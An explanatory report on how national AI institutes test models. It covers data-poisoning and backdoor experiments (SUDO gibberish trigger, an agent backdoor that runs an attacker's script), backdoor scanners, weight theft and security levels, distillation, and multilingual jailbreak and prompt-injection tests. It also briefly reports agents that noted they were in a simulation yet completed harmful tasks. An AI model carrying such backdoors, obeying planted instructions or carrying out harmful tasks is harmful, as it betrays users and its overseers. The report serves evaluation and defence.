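The developers of Evo 2, a model of genome sequences, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from its training data. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, researchers then partly restored the abilities of concern by training the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. GovAI concludes that filtering slows attackers down but doesn't block them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) introduces BioRiskEval,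 a framework for testing how well such filters hold up, which an institute could use instead of building its own test from scratch.

The difference from language models may arise because an attacker has less to teach a genome model. A genome model has already learned a lot from related organisms, so a small set of public sequences may be enough to fill the gap, whereas a language model would have to learn practical knowledge scattered over many papers. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies used different models, tasks and amounts of training.

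For many biological models, even an imperfect filter would be an improvement. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that only 1.4% of biological models other than language models had any safeguards, compared with 95% of frontier language models.

Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because much of the skill is ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a fault in a large program already has much of the ability needed to exploit one. A developer who removed enough material to prevent this would probably also make the model worse at the work customers want it to do.

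### A lead of a few months

UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes attacks on three simulated networks with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that AISI didn't have to jailbreak or alter Kimi, which refused none of the tasks, and that each successful attack cost about $42.

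Results like these raise an objection to much of the testing that institutes do. Institutes spend weeks attacking the safeguards of closed models, but a few months later anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no working safeguards. A criminal who can't get past OpenAI's classifiers may only have to wait for such a model.

The length of the wait depends on what one measures. Analysts usually find a closed model that scored about as well as the open one and count the months between their releases. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and in December it judged that the gap had broadly held. Mythos 5, a closed model, came out in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and made its weights downloadable in November, about five months after Mythos 5.

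The estimated gap can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, while CAISI put it eight months behind. AISI's estimates of the gap may also be slightly too high, because its staff did not tune their setup to get the best performance from the open models.

The UK AI Security Institute replies that these months give defenders time to prepare, and some evidence suggests that defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a vulnerability protects users only after someone has written a fix and they have installed it.

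The reply also assumes that the safeguards hold for most of that time. If a jailbreak for a new model becomes public after one month, attackers get the ability four months early, and defenders have one month to prepare instead of five. Expert tests of closed models help show whether this is likely. A safeguard has to last for months, though not forever, to be worth having, and an institute could plan its retests around that period.

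Some people doubt that capable open models do as much harm as the institutes fear. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relays an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and investigators who find malicious code often can't tell which model, if any, wrote it. A month is also a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have it discovered. Still, the lack of known cases is a reason not to treat a model's score on a simulated network as a forecast of damage.

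Preparation time also helps more in some fields than in others. A software company can often repair a flaw within days and send the update to millions of computers. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years, so a five-month lead would help much less against a model that could design a dangerous virus. Delaying such a model's release or filtering its training data would probably protect people better than a few months' warning.

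## Poisoned training data

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can post. An attacker can post text that plants a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until a trigger sets it off. Poisoned text is harder to filter out than text about dangerous biology, because developers usually don't know what to look for.

In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an experiment that contradicted what researchers had generally assumed, that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

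### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data. The poisoned data was meant to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish whenever it read the word SUDO in angle brackets. An attacker could put such a trigger on a website to make backdoored models useless when they read its pages.

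Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the clean data. The standard amount of clean text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. To separate the effects of model size and data quantity, they also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the standard amount. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

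To measure success, they had the models continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, given the text before it. Choosing evenly among 50 tokens at each step gives a perplexity of 50. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than coherent text, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

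The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents and worked on every model with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The researchers tried only three counts, so the threshold could still differ somewhat between model sizes. But Anthropic's charts of the training runs show the backdoor appearing after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smallest model and 100 to 125 in the two largest, so larger models were no harder to poison.

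The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the clean data, that is

- 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

If the attacker had needed the same share in both cases, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make this work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

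### Harder behaviours and later training

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behavior a backdoor could trigger, and 13 billion parameters is small by frontier standards. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in 2024, has 671 billion. Companies also train a model further before release, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this training may remove a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tried a simplified version of this later training on models with the German backdoor. About 100 corrective examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it to almost zero on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. However, the corrective examples were German questions with English answers, so they targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, whereas a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to correct.

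Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor against a fuller training process. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. When a user's request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's website. With a trigger like this, an attacker wouldn't have to plant anything on the victim's machine.

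With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. The clean training had hardly weakened the backdoor. Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software update, worked far better than sample conversations, which achieved only 3.2%. Such documents are also harder to filter out, because ordinary prose is harder to spot than a strange transcript.

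But the attack needed far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger (a rare string of characters), the attack worked on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 tries at each. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so they didn't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grows.

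The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' main test, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a planted bias in favour of one company over a rival and found that later training removed more of it from larger models. The largest model in that study had only 1.3 billion parameters, and a mild bias is very different from a command tied to a trigger, so neither trend can safely be assumed to hold for frontier models.

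*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that were almost inactive until harmless further training strengthened them. An institute that tested a model only before such training could miss the backdoor.

### From a web page to a training set

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, which a real attacker can't do. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would get that far. They simulated the posting, so as not to harm real websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language and quality:

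0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have comment sections. The attacker could do this with a script. Advertisements wouldn't work, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

The two results are hard to combine, though, because the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment were much longer and mostly gibberish. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in natural language.

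### Searching a finished model

A national institute can run experiments like these to find out how many documents an attack needs and which kinds of training remove it. Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, ran the 72-model experiment, but Souly, of AISI, ran most of the others on existing models. The team used public British supercomputers.

Certifying that a finished frontier model has no backdoor is much harder, because the institute doesn't know the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

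*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search for triggers. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and the scanner uses this to recover those examples. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples with their triggers.

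The scanner then picks out recurring strings and checks whether each one changes how the model works. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and unlike its normal answer, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need an exact match.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase, and five of six that wrote insecure code after a trigger. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. It needs the weights but not the training data. The models had at most 14 billion parameters. All had acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so how well the scanner detects backdoors from the first stage of training is unknown.

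A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than the detection rate suggests. If an institute thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 36 in 41 backdoors, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. But if half of all plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 0.56%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

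The best public test on very large models was a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours putting backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, and gave contestants the full weights and access to the models' internal activity. About 15 people found the backdoor in a small warm-up model, and three fully solved one of the large models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The contestants also knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas an institute would not know this about the models it tests.

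Other methods give partial information. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a white-box method that was tried on a model whose backdoor trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method found phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested methods for finding the trigger when the tester already knows the harmful behaviour. These worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

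False alarms are a problem too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that rated clean models "suspicious" when tried on three poisoned models and five clean ones. An institute that acted on such ratings could accuse an innocent company. NIST has run more than 16 detection challenges with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024). Some of the methods tried in these challenges are trained on the weights of many models already known to be clean or poisoned, and nobody has such a collection of frontier models.

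A backdoor is easier to detect when it is triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites classifiers that read a model's internal activity and scored a triggered case higher than a normal one in more than 99% of comparisons. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy from outputs alone, on one backdoored model. Methods like these could serve as alarms while a model is in use, but they can't show beforehand that it has no backdoor, because there is nothing to detect until somebody supplies the trigger.

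### Checking data and supply chains

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to act first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. This argument is reasonable for developers, but an outside institute seldom sees the training data. CAISI can download many of the foreign models it is meant to check for backdoors, but not the text they were trained on.

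Even with access to the training data, an institute would achieve little by reading a random sample. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a sample of a million has only about a 22% chance of containing one. Filters can check every document, but they have to catch almost all the poisoned ones. If an attacker gets 25,000 documents into the raw data, a filter that removes 99% of them still leaves 250.

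An institute could measure how well a company's filters work without seeing the whole dataset. The company would add harmless, marked documents designed by the institute to a copy of its raw data, run its usual filters, and report how many got through. The institute could also ask for records of where the data came from and who could change it. If somebody later discovered a poisoned source, these records would show which models had trained on it. IAPS's *AI Integrity* recommends auditable records of this kind, along with protection against insiders, but describes all current approaches as significantly underdeveloped.

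Some supply-chain checks are already routine. Standard security scanners look for ordinary malware that an attacker could hide in a model's files to run when the model is loaded. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can confirm that a company is running the version the institute tested, but not that this version was clean.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do, for instance by running it in an isolated environment and requiring a person to approve risky commands. An institute can test these controls without knowing any attacker's trigger by planting a backdoor in its own agent, activating the backdoor, and checking whether the controls stop the resulting command.

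## Theft and copying of models

The safeguards around a closed model work only while its maker keeps the weights private. A thief who copied them could do whatever anyone can do with an open-weight model. The American research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that, to use the model, the thief would need little more than computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. By then, the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

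### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises the Washington Post's account. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude.

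The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral, which sells security tools, called its findings a wake-up call for every company in America. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

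Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

The intrusion is weak evidence about the protection of weights. A company can keep its weights on separate servers under much stricter controls than its sales software, and the published accounts don't describe Cathedral trying to get from the sales software to those servers. According to Anthropic, Cathedral had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. That failure is also weak evidence of good protection, because a foreign intelligence service could keep trying for years.

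The intrusion may matter more for research ideas. Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that the techniques behind a model, unlike its weights, are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A brief conversation can reveal some of them.

Ordinary business data can also help an attacker reach a model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that guessed the restricted model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits. The group had learned those habits from a hack of Mercor, a recruitment company. It was then able to use the model, which is a lesser breach than copying its weights.

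OpenAI had a similar intrusion in July. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) reports that three people from the start-up Hacktron AI got in through Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's community forum. They combined two critical flaws to take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron said it had reached OpenAI's internal code repository, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). A bug bounty like this is a cheap way to find flaws, but participants choose where to look and may stop at the first flaw that earns a reward.

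### The RAND security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the added measures | Some of the added tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login and access logs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, with every copy monitored | Outside reviews and a bug bounty |
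| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted access through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security | Continuous penetration testing, and attacks by an elite outside team that can see the design and code |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers | Attempts to steal the weights, by testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
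| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers | A search for unknown flaws in critical software |

To draw up the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally placed a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it defends against.

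The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An auditor who finds every SL4 measure in place has therefore confirmed that the company followed RAND's list, but not that the measures would stop a state from stealing the weights. RAND describes the lists as a starting point, not a compliance regime.

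Limiting outgoing data can give a company time to notice that someone is stealing a model's weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If hardware caps the connection at one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether companies could impose such limits without severely hampering legitimate use.

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. A cross-industry group, with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, has since drafted a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for networks with no outside connection and "weight enclaves" that run only approved code. The standard is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, but some of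 the work has to start years ahead because companies can't quickly rebuild data centres or redesign chips.

### What companies say about themselves

Companies publish little about which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker could offer only a personal estimate because the information was not public. The speaker also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

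Anthropic has described more of its approach than most developers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which includes protecting weights from theft. The name resembles RAND's SL3, which covers insider threats, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic widened this exclusion in a footnote earlier that month. It had previously applied only to highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

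Anthropic's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry. This recommendation is a target and does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now considers some commitments sensible only if other companies match them. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework also recommended RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities, but these are targets too.

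Anthropic also published a risk report in February 2026 with about two pages on weight security. That is enough space to list the main controls, but not to show outsiders whether they work.

### Checking a company's claims

An institute can begin by reading the company's security policies, network plans and past test reports. This takes few resources, shows what the company is trying to achieve, and can reveal exclusions like the one in Anthropic's footnote. But these documents describe how things are meant to work, and staff may act differently when a deadline is close.

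Interviews can uncover some of these differences, but not weaknesses that staff don't know about. An engineer may mention a copy of the weights that somebody made for an experiment and never deleted. The institute should interview engineers separately from their managers and ask each engineer to describe a recent piece of work, because people tend to say yes when asked whether they follow the rules.

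In an audit, the institute checks the company's security controls directly. It can compare the list of people allowed to use the weights with the access logs, search the company's storage for stray copies, and try to send a large file past the limit on outgoing data. An audit gives good evidence about each control it covers, but the auditors could miss an unexpected route to the weights, such as a flaw in the sales department's software.

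An authorised penetration test, in which testers attack the company as a criminal or spy would, can find ways to steal a model. To test the security of the weights, the company could store a large dummy file under the same protection as the real weights and challenge the testers to copy it. If they succeed, the company has a serious problem to fix. Failure may only reflect the testers' skill, time and starting point, as in a search for jailbreaks.

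The starting point matters most when the company has several layers of security. Suppose there are four, and a given attack has a 20% chance of getting through each, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all four is

0.2⁴ = 0.0016

or 1 in 625. Testers who always started outside would need about 1,900 independent attempts for a 95% chance of even one success. They would learn much more by starting some attacks inside each layer, for instance with an employee's laptop or a login to the research network. They should also run some attacks from the outside all the way in, because the layers may not be independent. A single administrator's password might open all of them.

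An institute has good reason to do this work itself rather than leave it to the company. A company has strong commercial reasons to protect its weights, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't produce enough security. If someone used stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer much of the harm.

### How supervisors test banks

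Financial supervisors already arrange tests of this kind. The Bank of England has a scheme called CBEST, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In such a test, specialists first study who is likely to attack the firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers.

The testers attack the systems the bank uses every day. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, so it also measures whether the bank's defenders notice the attack. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attacks together, and the bank writes a repair plan. Under the EU rules, the attack lasts at least twelve weeks. With preparation and follow-up, the exercise can take most of a year.

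The bank pays for the test, and prices are rarely public. Five testers working five days a week for twelve weeks at an assumed $2,000 a day each would cost $600,000, not counting the preliminary research or the bank's own staff. This would be a small expense for a frontier AI company.

The supervisor oversees the scope and conduct of the test, while specialist firms do most of the technical work, so it doesn't need to employ the hackers itself. An AI institute could use the same arrangement, though it would need a few people who understand how AI companies store and run their models. It would also have to guard the results, since a thief could use them to plan an attack.

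The British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, are in a weaker position than bank supervisors because they have no power to order a test. The EU, however, imposes security duties on the makers of the most capable models. The two institutes have attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and agents, but none of the tests that they and the companies have described included an attempt to steal weights. A government could have run such a test in secret and would have good reasons not to publish the details.

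A bank-style test would also be far too small to establish SL5. Five people working for twelve weeks is 60 person-weeks. The attacker in the draft SL5 standard would put in about 104,000 person-weeks over two years, more than 1,700 times as much. States have also spent decades collecting unpublished software flaws and gaining access to suppliers. RAND warns that estimates of an attack's cost can mislead, because a state can cheaply reuse tools it has already paid for. To test a claim of SL4 or SL5, an institute would need help from its country's intelligence agencies, and even they could imitate only some of what a rival state might do.

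### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of a model's ability without breaking into anything. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. If x is a question, y the answer and q(y|x) the probability that the new model gives to that answer, the training minimises the average of

−log q(y|x)

over all the collected pairs. The new model has different weights but may perform nearly as well on the kinds of task the questions covered.

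OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Anthropic gave more detail in February 2026, when it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment and request data, and other technical clues.

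These figures are useful evidence of large-scale collection, but outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts without Anthropic's logs. The figures also don't show how much the rivals' models improved. Similar answers from two models wouldn't show this either, because the public web contains a lot of text written by Claude and ChatGPT, and a developer can train on it without opening an account.

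Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer could easily reach. One of RAND's SL3 measures limits how many queries a user can make with the same credentials, but it would do little here unless the company could link the accounts.

An institute could measure how much a rival would gain by training on the answers of a company's model, and how quickly the company would notice. With the company's permission, it would collect a fixed number of answers through ordinary accounts, train an open-weight model on them, and test the result on new tasks. It would also train a second copy of the open-weight model on the same number of answers from a freely available model, since almost any good training data might help. For example, the open-weight model might score 40% before training, 50% after training on the free answers and 60% after training on the company's answers, while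 the company's model scores 80%. The company's answers would then have closed a quarter of the 40-point gap beyond what the free answers did.

The institute could test detection the same way as account bans against jailbreakers, varying the number of accounts and the pace of the questions without warning the company's monitoring staff. A small test should be affordable. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, 100,000 answers would cost $1,500 and 16 million would cost $240,000.

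A small trial might badly underestimate what a rival could gain from millions of answers, so the institute should repeat the training with, for example, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 answers and see whether the gains are levelling off. The company can't prevent distillation completely while it sells useful answers, but it can make copying slower and more expensive, for instance by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. The institute could measure how much this helps by running the same experiment with and without that reasoning.

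## Joint tests by smaller institutes

Most national institutes have less money and less access to unreleased models than the British and American ones. They can still test models that anyone can download or pay to use, and some have staff who speak languages that the large institutes cover poorly. Members of the international network have pooled these language skills in three joint exercises. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The network published the third and largest in July 2025. The United States belongs to the network but did not take part in the second or third exercise.

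### Refusals in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Attackers can write in any language, so they can exploit a weakness in any one of them. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts included 251 jailbreaks from a public collection, and the rest concerned crime, privacy and intellectual property. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were relevant and harmless.

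On average, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, and no language fell more than about 15 percentage points below English. The models' defences were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language.

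Literal translation caused some odd results. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright infringement in Canada, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016. An AI model also graded the answers and disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15.0% of those in Telugu. Most often, it accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, an error that an institute without Telugu speakers could not have noticed in the Telugu answers.

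### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: the United Kingdom, France, the European Commission, Canada, Kenya, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led those on cybersecurity.

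In the tests for fraud and leaks, the participants used two unnamed models, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Each model attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages (English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu). In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something malicious, such as a fake passport. In 38, the request was harmless, but the agent came across planted instructions to send data or money to a stranger. The other 25 were harmless requests that a careless agent could mishandle, for instance by posting a list of tweets that included a password.

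Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, though Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. The participants translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, and adapted some of them to local life. In the Hindi version, for example, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money. People graded every result, as did two other AI models. Singapore kept the models' grades off the main grading sheets to avoid influencing the human graders.

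Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. With 156 tasks and a single run, each score has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

### What counted as a pass

These pass rates do not measure how often attacks succeeded, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't get a tool to work. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret when passing means refusing one kind of task and completing another.

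A model could also appear secure because it was incompetent. Planted instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team suspected that the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi. The models often began a harmful task but failed to finish it. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The Korean results are stronger evidence of a real gap. South Korea's institute compared 239 pairs of results for the same task in English and Korean. The agent passed only in English in 50 pairs and only in Korean in nine, a difference far too large to be chance. The cause is less certain. The agents tended to act immediately in Korean where they asked for confirmation in English, but faulty translations or stricter graders could also have contributed.

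The AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of results for the better judge and 23% to 41% for the other. An overall pass rate can hide such errors completely. Japan's institute published one judge's pass rates for one of the agents in English, next to those of its human graders. Converted into numbers of tasks, they are:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to the AI judge |
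|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request with planted instructions | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The totals agree exactly because the judge's errors cancelled out. It was too lenient with malicious users and too strict about hijacking, and it must have got at least 30 tasks wrong.

Some agents remarked that they were in a simulation and carried out the harmful task anyway, so they might have been more careful with real bank accounts. Others copied the planted instructions as ordinary text instead of treating them as commands, which suggests that the attacks were poorly designed. Most of the attacks were also fixed ones from public collections. CAISI's tailored attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown that even a perfect score against such a collection would be weak evidence of resistance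 to hijacking.

### Settings and faults in the cybersecurity tests

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity tests on two more open-weight models. These tests measured hacking ability, not resistance to attack, and mainly aimed to find out which settings change the result. The models had ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from InterCode.

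The choice of benchmark affected the results most. The better model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on InterCode and a tenth on Cybench. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. More randomness in the output (a higher "temperature") hurt one model, but it is unclear which, because Seah and colleagues name one in their detailed analysis and the other in their summary.

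Faults in the test environment probably lowered the scores. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, and this error alone spoiled four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. When an institute is testing whether a model is dangerous, a broken test is worse than no test because it can produce a low score that wrongly suggests the model is safe.

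Repeated attempts mattered because, on about half the InterCode puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The uncertainty in the average shrank little after five attempts, which is useful to know for an institute that can't run ten. The fraud and leakage results came from only one attempt at each task.

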